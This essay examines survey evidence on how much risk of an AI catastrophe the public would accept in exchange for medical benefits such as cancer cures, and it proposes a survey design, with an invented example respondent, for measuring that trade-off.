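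The answers of the 48 percent who would pause are harder to interpret, because some of them may accept a fair amount of risk but believe the danger is even greater. The question's wording also included a reason for pausing unrelated to danger, that AI is already advanced enough.

Support for a pause differed somewhat by party. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58 percent would pause and 28 percent would continue, compared with 44 and 40 percent of Trump voters. Both groups were equally likely to be almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, so the gap over pausing may partly reflect how they feel about taking risks or about the industry, and not only how much danger they see.

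There is better evidence that general attitudes to risk matter. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports a daily survey that asked people how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" was about 0.2 points higher on average for each extra point on that scale, or 2 points higher from one end to the other. This suggests that a country's average limit would hide large differences between cautious and adventurous people. It doesn't prove that adventurous people accept a higher risk of catastrophe, because they might also be more optimistic about technology.

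Even someone fairly willing to take risks could be among the 86 percent who want safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Anyone who thinks standards would delay AI by less than a year and cut the risk by at least 0.76 percentage points, the break-even cut for a year's delay, should support them, however much risk they would accept for a cure. Refusing to accept a month's delay, however large the gain in safety, would be much stronger evidence of a willingness to take risks, and at most 9 percent could hold that view.

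Most people want AI development to continue, but not at full speed. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for its pace, 47 percent chose to slow it down and 30 percent chose to stop companies from developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing over stopping. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is consistent with both, and eight in ten of its respondents thought the US government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

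People may want to slow down AI development for reasons other than the chance of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust those leaders might turn down a 1 percent risk from an AI company but accept the same risk from a public body they trusted.

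In the week of the resignation, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argued that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug. This is surely right about planes but wrong about drugs, at least for people who are ill. The HIV patients in Boston would accept a median risk of 10 percent for a cure.

### Hope for cures

Anthropic's survey of about 52,000 Americans found that 48 percent put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses of AI. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is believable because CBS News also found optimism about what AI will do for science. If Anthropic's sample was random, its sampling error is under half a percentage point, so a bigger survey would add little. But the question asked people to rank benefits against one another, so the other 52 percent may also want these cures very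 much and have named three things they want more.

Surveys that ask about both the benefits and the risks of AI usually find that people see both. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and describes their views as mixed, with respondents seeing risks as well as benefits. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey briefly explained "superhuman AI" and asked about its benefits and risks. Of the respondents, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That is close to a refusal, but the survey didn't specify how low the risk must be to count as "proven safe". A drug regulator calls a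 drug safe if it kills one patient in 100,000, and some respondents may have had a similar standard in mind.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a German survey, is the most thorough attempt to measure risk and benefit together. A representative sample of 1,100 people rated short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, which gave about 230 ratings per statement. They used six-point scales to rate how likely each outcome was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

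Average perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 percent of the differences between statements in people's average overall feeling. Benefit had a weight of +0.71 and risk −0.50. The perceived likelihood of the scenario made no significant difference. People associated many of the scenarios with high risks and limited benefits.

A year later the team compared the public with 119 academic AI experts (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. A lay person and an expert who agreed on how risky something was would therefore often still disagree on whether it was worth it. The two groups judged AI for medical diagnosis similarly, but differed more on AI deciding legal cases or political questions. The study did not test catastrophic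 risks, but if the difference in weights also holds for them, AI researchers will tend to accept a higher risk than the public.

### Why two ratings don't make an exchange rate

The units behind the two German weights are distances on a rating scale and do not correspond to any probability. Moving a few marks from "low-risk" toward "high-risk" could mean going from one in a million to one in a thousand for one respondent and from 1 percent to 10 percent for another. The ratio of the weights (0.71 ÷ 0.50, or about 1.4) suggests that people would accept 1.4 units of risk for each unit of benefit, but it can't be converted into a probability of harm that they would accept.

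The scale also stops at six, so someone who rates the risk of losing their job a five can rate human extinction at most a six, even if they think it a million times worse. Even the view that a shared catastrophe is 11 times as bad as an ordinary death would not fit on the scale. Brauner and colleagues also based the weight on personal risk. They had asked how harmful each development would be to society, but left those answers out of the analysis, so the result is little evidence of how people weigh a risk that everybody shares.

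Polls about concern have the same problem, and their answers are even coarser. Two people could both tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about human survival, and both tell Anthropic that curing cancer is among their top three uses of AI. One, whose sister has cancer, might accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to get the cure in time, while the other, who has three grandchildren, might accept only 0.01 percent. Their limits differ by a factor of 500, but none of the polls described so far would show the difference.

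Answers to separate questions about risk and benefit are also linked. Research on other technologies has long found that people who think a technology is risky tend to think it less useful. Some respondents probably answer both questions from one general feeling about AI. When they say that AI is dangerous and that its medical benefits are overrated, the second answer may not be a separate judgment about medicine, so subtracting one answer from the other would be a mistake.

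*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that showed people two proposed rules for AI side by side and asked which they preferred. One rule might aim to protect people from harm by AI and the other to strengthen technological innovation, and the researchers also varied whether the rule was national or international. This is a discrete choice experiment like those with heart and myeloma patients, and it shows which aim people prefer. It can't be used to calculate a maximum acceptable risk, because the survey didn't say how much safety or innovation each rule would add.

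### How much people want much longer lives

Even a well-designed question would get different answers depending on how much each person values the benefit. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed aging and let the average person live to at least 120. Of these adults, 38 percent said yes and 56 percent said no, though about two-thirds thought that most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, roughly a decade longer than Americans live on average.

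The result reversed when *my hobby running deranged surveys* asked people in early 2025 whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, assuming they could change their minds if they got bored. Sixty-six percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 20 percent were not sure. Each question went to a few hundred people who answer online polls for gift cards, and the pollster weighted the samples to match the census. The small sample sizes can't explain the 28-point gap between the two questions.

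The wording probably explains most of the difference. One reader suggested that 120 is close enough to real old age for people to picture illness and mental decline, which the online question ruled out. Another reader mentioned an academic survey that guaranteed physical and mental health, and the pollster thought its result was comparable to the 66 percent. Pew's question also let the average person live longer, while the online question was about the respondent, so Pew's respondents may have thought more about crowding. That explanation looks weaker because the answers barely changed when the pollster told people to assume that overpopulation and inequality were solved.

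People can also want something without wanting others to work on it. When asked whether technology for greatly extending healthy, youthful life should be a top priority for humanity, 35 percent of respondents said yes and 35 percent said no.

People seem to be wary of anything that sounds too good. Only 39 percent of respondents thought it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and 19 percent opposed it. One reader compared this to phoning people with an offer of half-price car insurance, when nearly everyone hangs up even though they would want it. Another knew people who say no to living forever when they mean that nothing lasts forever. If a survey promises 1,000 years of health, some people will react in these ways, and their answers will be counted as placing a low value on long life. The polling company may also object to the wording. In this case, it objected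 to a clause saying that people could choose to die at any time, and accepted "change your mind" instead.

National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* asked about smaller sacrifices for ten more healthy years. A third of Americans would give up alcohol for good, but only 15 percent would give up their favorite food, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing. By the simplest life-expectancy formula, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 20 percent risk of immediate death for ten more years (10 ÷ 50). Very few people who won't give up their favorite food for those years would take that risk. They may not have believed that giving up a food would bring ten years, they may have answered for fun, or they may care much less about years that are decades away than the formula implies, as the surveys on delayed risks also found.

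Only 9 percent of the same respondents thought of aging as a medical condition that science should try to treat, and 72 percent were concerned about the risks of new longevity technologies. So some people would count the medicine itself as one of the dangers of AI.

These differences lower the highest limits from the life-expectancy calculations. A person with 40 years left who wants to live only ten years longer than expected has a limit of 20 percent, whether AI offers 20 more years or 1,400. If that person also thinks a shared death is 11 times as bad as a separate one, the limit is about 2 percent (10 ÷ 450). Someone who wants no extra years, as many of Pew's respondents said, has no reason to accept any risk to get them, but might still accept some to spare a child from leukemia.

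### Would most people refuse a 1 percent risk?

Häggström expected ordinary people to refuse a 95 percent risk, a 20 percent risk and even a 1 percent risk for the chance to live to 1,000. His first two predictions are well supported. Most of the HIV patients in Boston would refuse a 20 percent risk, though they were sick and risking only their own lives. Nothing in the polls suggests that healthy people would accept a higher risk to everybody's lives.

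A 1 percent risk is a much closer case, by a rough calculation. Suppose that only people who want a very long life would take any risk for it, and that they are as willing as the Boston patients, 73 percent of whom would take a cure with a 1 percent chance of death. Using the 66 percent who would live forever in good health, about 48 percent of the public would accept the risk (0.66 × 0.73). Using Pew's 38 percent, about 28 percent would. Both are below half, even before counting the fact that the catastrophe would kill other people too, so on these numbers Häggström would be right.

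But he chose the benefit that suits his argument. Far more people want a cure for cancer than want to live to 1,000, and people who don't want to grow very old still have parents and children who get sick. If 90 percent of the public would value the medicine and 73 percent of them would take the risk, the share of the public willing to take it rises to 66 percent. Nobody has measured the first figure, and the second comes from patients whose choice would not have endangered anyone else. If the second figure were 55 percent, the share would be just under half.

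The polls that look most favorable to Häggström are weaker evidence than they seem. The 75 percent of people who call building superintelligence a bad idea were not told about any cure or that the risk is 1 percent. If 66 percent of Americans would like to live forever, which superintelligence might make possible, and 75 percent think building it is a bad idea, then at least 41 percent must hold both views (66 + 75 − 100). Those people might have weighed the two and decided that the risk is too high, or they might never have connected them.

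The reader who told Häggström that 1 percent was clearly worth it also had in mind a better deal, in which every later generation would live good lives of 1,000 years too. Someone who cares about future generations would then count a larger gain as well as a larger loss. The reader warned Häggström not to take the result of a referendum for granted, and asked whether Donald Trump's two election victories had also clashed with Häggström's experience of ordinary people. This is a fair objection to judging public opinion by one's acquaintances, and it applies to the reader's acquaintances too.

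Häggström also replied that it takes a great deal of wishful thinking to believe the risk is as low as 1 percent, or even 20. Much of the public also seems to doubt that the risk is so low, since about two-thirds see at least a moderate chance of destruction. If a survey asks such people to suppose a 1 percent risk, many will answer as if it were 20. Some of the refusals Häggström expects would therefore come from people who would have accepted the risk if they had believed it was 1 percent.

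## How a survey could pose the trade between AI catastrophe and medicine

A researcher could ask about an AI catastrophe and a cure for cancer much as Viscusi and colleagues asked about car crashes and bronchitis, but have people choose between two worlds instead of two places to live. Nobody appears to have done this, so any example answer has to be invented.

### Defining the catastrophe and fixing its probability

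In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording suits a forecast but is too broad for a question about trading risks, because some people would accept a fairly high risk of losing control to AI but almost no risk of AI killing them. A survey could use a narrower definition, in which AI systems kill everyone, or all but a few people, within days and without warning. The speed matters because people in Newcastle considered a cancer death much worse when it followed a long illness.

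Respondents should also know that jobs, incomes and freedoms are the same in both worlds. Otherwise some will count wealth as a benefit and others unemployment as a harm. A second group could answer the same questions about a catastrophe with another cause, such as an engineered virus. If this group accepts more risk from the virus than the first group accepts from AI, the difference reflects feelings about AI or the companies that build it.

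The researcher has to supply the probabilities because people's own beliefs are so far apart. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the one put to AI researchers. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers'. This audience doesn't represent the public, but any large sample will include some people who agree with them and many who think the risk is zero.

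Arguments are unlikely to bring people's estimates of the risk together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists debate with "superforecasters", generalists who are unusually good at prediction. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither had changed the other's views much.

Respondents therefore have to assume that the stated numbers are right. In the American survey on cancer and car deaths, a large majority said they could do this, but their own beliefs still affected their choices. Researchers should also ask people what they think the probabilities are, but only after the trades, so that the question doesn't put a competing number in their minds while they choose.

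### Writing both risks in the same units

The survey needs to state both risks over the same period and with the same denominator. EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) mentions an American survey in which 32 percent of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Economists writing in the same volume found that a common denominator largely avoids the problem. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against the "1 in x" format because some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is bigger than a 1-in-500 chance, since 700 is bigger than 500. It recommends using counts of people for chances below 1 percent and giving the same figure in more than one format.

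How a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the four-month debate, also asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the x in "1 in x" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute wrote in the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, we can't tell which mattered more. Many people seem to have no firm probability in mind, which is another reason for a survey to give them one.

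A count out of 10,000, with the percentage in brackets, fits this advice, and people can picture 10,000 as the population of a small town. In *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation*, Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988) surveyed people about household chemicals and gave injuries per 2 million homes because the respondents' state, North Carolina, had about that many. They suspected that a less concrete number would have meant less to people.

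A shared risk needs different wording, because a catastrophe risk of 10 in 10,000 does not mean that ten people in the town die. The question therefore has to describe people in the case of cancer and chances in the case of catastrophe:

> In World A, 200 of every 10,000 people (2 percent) die of cancer in the next ten years. There are also 10 chances in 10,000 (0.1 percent) that AI kills everyone in that time.
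>
> In World B, AI has led to better medicines, and 120 of every 10,000 people (1.2 percent) die of cancer in the next ten years. There are *x* chances in 10,000 that AI kills everyone in that time.
>
> Which world would you rather live in?

The cancer figure for World A is realistic. About 600,000 of 340 million Americans die of cancer each year, or nearly 180 in 10,000 over a decade.

### Pictures and practice

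Even with good wording, people may see both 10 in 10,000 and 30 in 10,000 as just "tiny". In one survey about air bags, people would pay only 23 percent more for a risk reduction of 10 in 10,000 than for one of 5 in 10,000. Pictures seem to help. The EPA volume has early results from a telephone survey of 1,104 Americans about an air bag that would cut their yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. The risk started at 2.5 in 10,000 for some people and 2.0 in 10,000 for others, so the first group was offered twice the reduction and should have been willing to pay about twice as much. Most respondents had received one of three pictures by post before the interview.

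| Picture | Price for the larger reduction ÷ price for the smaller one |
|---|---|
| Sheet of 25,000 dots | 1.92 |
| Risk ladder, each step a multiple of the last | 1.65 |
| Risk ladder, equal steps | 1.37 |
| None | 1.10 |

A risk ladder is a vertical scale marked with familiar dangers, such as lightning and house fires. Each group had fewer than 300 people, and the difference between the group shown dots and the group shown no picture is only about twice its standard error, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. The published version, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, supports the main result that people who saw any of the pictures would pay more for the larger reduction, while people who saw none would not clearly do so.

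Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks*, found by contrast that focus groups struggled with a ladder on which each step multiplied the risk. The groups were helping to prepare a survey about chemicals in the drinking water of Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000 people. Carson and Mitchell switched to equal steps, magnified the bottom of the ladder about 19 times, and then magnified the bottom of that part by as much again. People found this much easier to follow. They also wanted the ladder to show car accidents, but thought hang gliding was irrelevant because nobody has to do it.

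For the AI question, a sheet of 10,000 squares, 100 to a row, is probably the better choice. Cancer deaths in World A would fill two rows. The catastrophe would fill 10 squares in World A and, if *x* is 30, 30 squares in World B. But if both risks are on one sheet, respondents may be tempted to count the dark squares and choose the world with fewer, as somebody who cared only about their own survival would. Half of the sample could instead see two sheets, one showing 10,000 people and the other 10,000 possible futures. A risk ladder has a similar problem. On Viscusi's 1993 figures, about 20 in 10,000 Americans died in car crashes over ten years, and a catastrophe risk marked just below car crashes may look ordinary.

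Practice questions identify people who have not understood the task. In the cancer survey, 136 of 1,010 people failed a question in which one area was safer on both counts, even after a chance to change their answer. The researchers dropped them, along with 17 who rejected a description of their own choice but would not change that choice, and 69 who had no preference, which left 788. Since the practice questions also biased later answers toward whichever area had been safer, the AI survey should use practice questions about two unrelated risks, such as fires and falls.

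### One respondent's answers

Suppose that an invented respondent, a 45-year-old with two children, starts with *x* at 50, and the computer adjusts the number after each answer.

| Question | Catastrophe risk in World B | Answer | How many times as bad as a cancer death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 in 10,000 | A is better | more than 80 ÷ 40 = 2 |
| 2 | 20 in 10,000 | B is better | less than 80 ÷ 10 = 8 |
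| 3 | 40 in 10,000 | A is better | more than 80 ÷ 30 = 2.7 |
| 4 | 30 in 10,000 | equally good | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 |

She accepts 20 more units of catastrophe risk in return for 80 fewer units of cancer risk. Her exchange rate is therefore 0.25, which means she counts catastrophe risk four times as heavily as cancer risk. Her maximum acceptable risk for this medicine is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 percent.

The computer could more quickly find the highest *x* a person would accept by using the first answers to choose the later questions. The program in the household chemicals survey estimated from two answers how much each person cared about injuries relative to money, then offered three more choices near the point where that person should be indifferent. A careless first answer would lead such a program to choose the wrong later questions, so it should also include one question far from its estimate.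 Researchers could instead ask people to name the highest *x* they would accept, but this may produce different answers. In the chemicals survey, people put a higher value on avoiding injuries when they chose between pairs of products than when they named a price.

Two more questions would show whether the respondent was weighing the numbers. If the medicine prevented 160 cancer deaths instead of 80, she should accept twice the added risk, so *x* should be 50. If the catastrophe risk in World A were 110 instead of 10, she should stop at 130, because only the added 20 matters. Someone following the rule "I won't let the risk more than triple" would stop at 330.

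### Why a selfish person might give the same answer

A person who cared only about their own survival would stop at *x* = 90, where World B has 80 more chances of dying in a catastrophe and 80 fewer of dying of cancer. The invented respondent stopped at 30. She may have done so because she cares about her children and everyone else who would die, or because she dislikes large disasters in themselves. But the table shows that people who care about nobody else could also stop in many different places, depending on how they understand the offer.

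| A selfish respondent who… | Highest *x* accepted |
|---|---|
| takes every number at face value | 90 |
| thinks dying of cancer is 1.4 times as bad as a sudden death | 122 |
| thinks the cancer deaths prevented are ten years further off, and discounts them by 4.5% or 8% a year | 62 or 47 |
| overweights small chances | 49 |
| expects a one-in-four chance of getting the medicine | 30 |
| thinks the added AI risk is really twice as large and the medicine half as good | 30 |
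| is 30 years old, with a personal cancer risk of 15 in 10,000 | 16 |
| is 75 years old, with a personal cancer risk of 1,000 in 10,000 | 410 |

The row on small chances reflects a common finding, described in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), that people tend to treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. If the weight a person gives to a small chance is proportional to that chance raised to the power 0.6 (an illustrative figure), a rise from 10 to 49 in 10,000 feels as big as a fall from 200 to 120 in 10,000. The last two rows assume that the medicine cuts everyone's risk of dying of cancer by 40 percent. The personal risks in those rows are invented but close to what Americans of those ages face.

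Someone who doubles the AI risk and halves the benefit gives exactly the same answer as someone who believes the numbers and thinks the catastrophe is four times as bad. In general,

**true weight = measured weight × (believed benefit ÷ stated benefit) ÷ (believed added risk ÷ stated added risk)**

For the doubter, this is 4 × ½ ÷ 2 = 1. Researchers can make this correction for each person if they ask about beliefs at the end of the survey, but it will only be as accurate as people's reports of what they were thinking.

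A more direct check would be to ask another version of the question, with the same numbers and the same medicine, in which the AI accident kills only the respondent. If she stops at 90 when she would die alone and at 30 when everybody would die, her concern for other people explains the whole gap. If she stops at 30 both times, that concern explains none of it.

### Linking the two risks through road deaths

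Cancer and an AI catastrophe differ in several ways at once, since cancer is slow and kills people separately. Researchers could split the comparison in two and use road deaths as the link. The invented respondent first compares catastrophe with road deaths, both of which are sudden. She accepts 2 more chances in 10,000 of a catastrophe for 12 fewer road deaths, so the catastrophe counts 6 times as much. She then accepts 12 more road deaths for 8 fewer cancer deaths, so cancer counts 1.5 times as much as a road death. Then

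**catastrophe relative to cancer = 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4**

which matches her direct answer. The second link has the advantage that economists have already measured it several times, so a strange result would be easy to spot. Britain's transport ministry uses a short chain of this kind to put a money value on road injuries. It multiplies the value of preventing a road death by how bad people think each injury is relative to dying.

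Errors also multiply along a chain. If each of the two links could be wrong by a factor of 2, the answer of 4 could be anywhere from 1 to 16. Independent random errors are seldom both that large in the same direction, so the likely range is narrower, about 1.5 to 11. That is still too wide to show whether a person thinks the catastrophe is slightly worse than cancer or ten times as bad.

People in the Newcastle survey, when asked directly, judged cancer in 2 years to be 9.3 times as bad as a road death in 2 years. Multiplying their other answers gives 18 if the link is cancer in 10 years (0.81 × 22.3) and 7.4 if it is cancer in 25 years (0.28 × 26.4). The margins of error on the links are wide enough to cover these differences, but a government with only one of the chains would not know that. An AI survey should therefore also ask the direct question and use the chain to check the answer.

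### Choices that would change the result

A survey could describe a medicine that lowers only the respondent's risk of cancer, or one that lowers everyone's. Magat and colleagues wanted to measure only private values, so their survey program stressed that an answer would affect "only YOUR household's costs". Many people in Carson and Mitchell's focus groups preferred cleaner water for the whole town to a filter in their own kitchen, because they liked knowing that their neighbors were safe too. If the catastrophe kills everyone but the medicine helps only the respondent, the trade will look much worse than a real one, in which other people would also get the medicine. The main version of the question should therefore describe a medicine that helps everyone.

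**Age and children.** The rows for the 30-year-old and the 75-year-old show how much selfish answers can differ if people think of their own risk of cancer. Researchers could give everybody the average risk, which is simpler, or the risk for their age, which is easier to believe. Age may also affect how people value a cure that comes late in life. *Two types of age effects* found that people expect to care more about reducing the risks they will face at older ages, but that this concern decreases as they get older. The survey should ask for age at the start, to draw each person a timeline, and ask about children at the end, because a parent who has just typed in the names and ages of three children will probably accept less risk than one who hasn't.

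**When the cure arrives.** If a question says only "in the next ten years", respondents could imagine a catastrophe next spring and a cure in year nine. The simplest solution is to spread the risk of catastrophe and the prevented cancer deaths evenly over the decade, and to tell some respondents that the prevented deaths come ten years later. The survey should also tell respondents to assume that no other cure for cancer is on the way, since a quarter of the people in the cancer survey were thinking of one.

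**Who gets it.** If the medicine reaches only one person in four, it prevents 20 cancer deaths per 10,000 people instead of 80. People who are confident they would get it may not mind, so the question has to state what share of people get the medicine and whether the respondent is one of them.

**A later, safer launch.** Suppose the respondent can also choose World C, where developers wait five years. The medicine then prevents only 40 cancer deaths in the decade, but safety research keeps the catastrophe risk down to 15 in 10,000. With her weight of 4, World C is better than World A by 40 − 4 × 5, or 20 units of cancer risk. World B is as good as World C when 80 − 4 × (*x* − 10) is also 20, so *x* is 25. The option of waiting lowers the highest risk she accepts for the fast launch from 30 to 25 in 10,000, although her view of cancer and catastrophe hasn't changed. A selfish person's limit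 falls from 90 to 55. Both new limits depend on how much safer the wait makes the launch, a number researchers would have to invent, like the others.

Testing all of these choices does not require a huge sample. The cancer survey had 180 versions and 788 usable answers, about four per version. That was enough because the researchers assigned each feature at random and could compare, for example, everyone who saw a two-year illness with everyone who saw a five-year one. With 2,000 respondents, each two-way comparison would have roughly 1,000 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points.

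### People who refuse any trade

Some respondents will choose World A even when *x* is 11. In the Newcastle survey, only about 3 percent of people gave this sort of unusable answer in all ten trades, so a much higher rate in an AI survey would probably have something to do with the catastrophe. The survey should offer these respondents a better trade, first by having the medicine prevent every cancer death and then by reducing the added risk to one in a million. It should then ask anyone who still chooses World A to explain why in their own words.

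Asking the question in the other direction would help explain the refusals. Suppose that World D has a catastrophe risk of 9 in 10,000 and 1,000 cancer deaths per 10,000, while World A has a risk of 10 in 10,000 and 200 cancer deaths per 10,000. A person who thinks no medical benefit can justify any added risk of extinction should choose World D. Most refusers would presumably hesitate at five times as many cancer deaths. Those who stay with World A do limit what they would give up for safety. They may have refused earlier because they objected to change, or to the idea of causing a catastrophe by choosing it.

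The treatment of these people can decide the result. Imagine 100 respondents who would accept the following added risks for 80 fewer cancer deaths per 10,000:

| Highest added catastrophe risk accepted | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 25 |
| 20 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 80 in 10,000 | 25 |

Without the 30 refusers, the median accepted risk is 20 in 10,000, so the typical person thinks the catastrophe is 4 times as bad as a cancer death. Including them lowers the median to 5 in 10,000, which makes the catastrophe 16 times as bad. A real policy that added a risk of 10 in 10,000 would be acceptable to 64 percent of the people willing to trade, but only 45 percent of all respondents. The mean weight cannot include the refusers, because someone who accepts no added risk has an infinite weight.

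Counting every refuser as a zero would also be a mistake, since some will have misread the question or rejected the idea that AI can cure anything. If researchers removed 12 of the 30 for those reasons, the median would go back up to 20. Judgments about what people meant could therefore change the result by a factor of four. Researchers should publish their rules for sorting refusals before they collect any answers, and report the results with and without the refusers.
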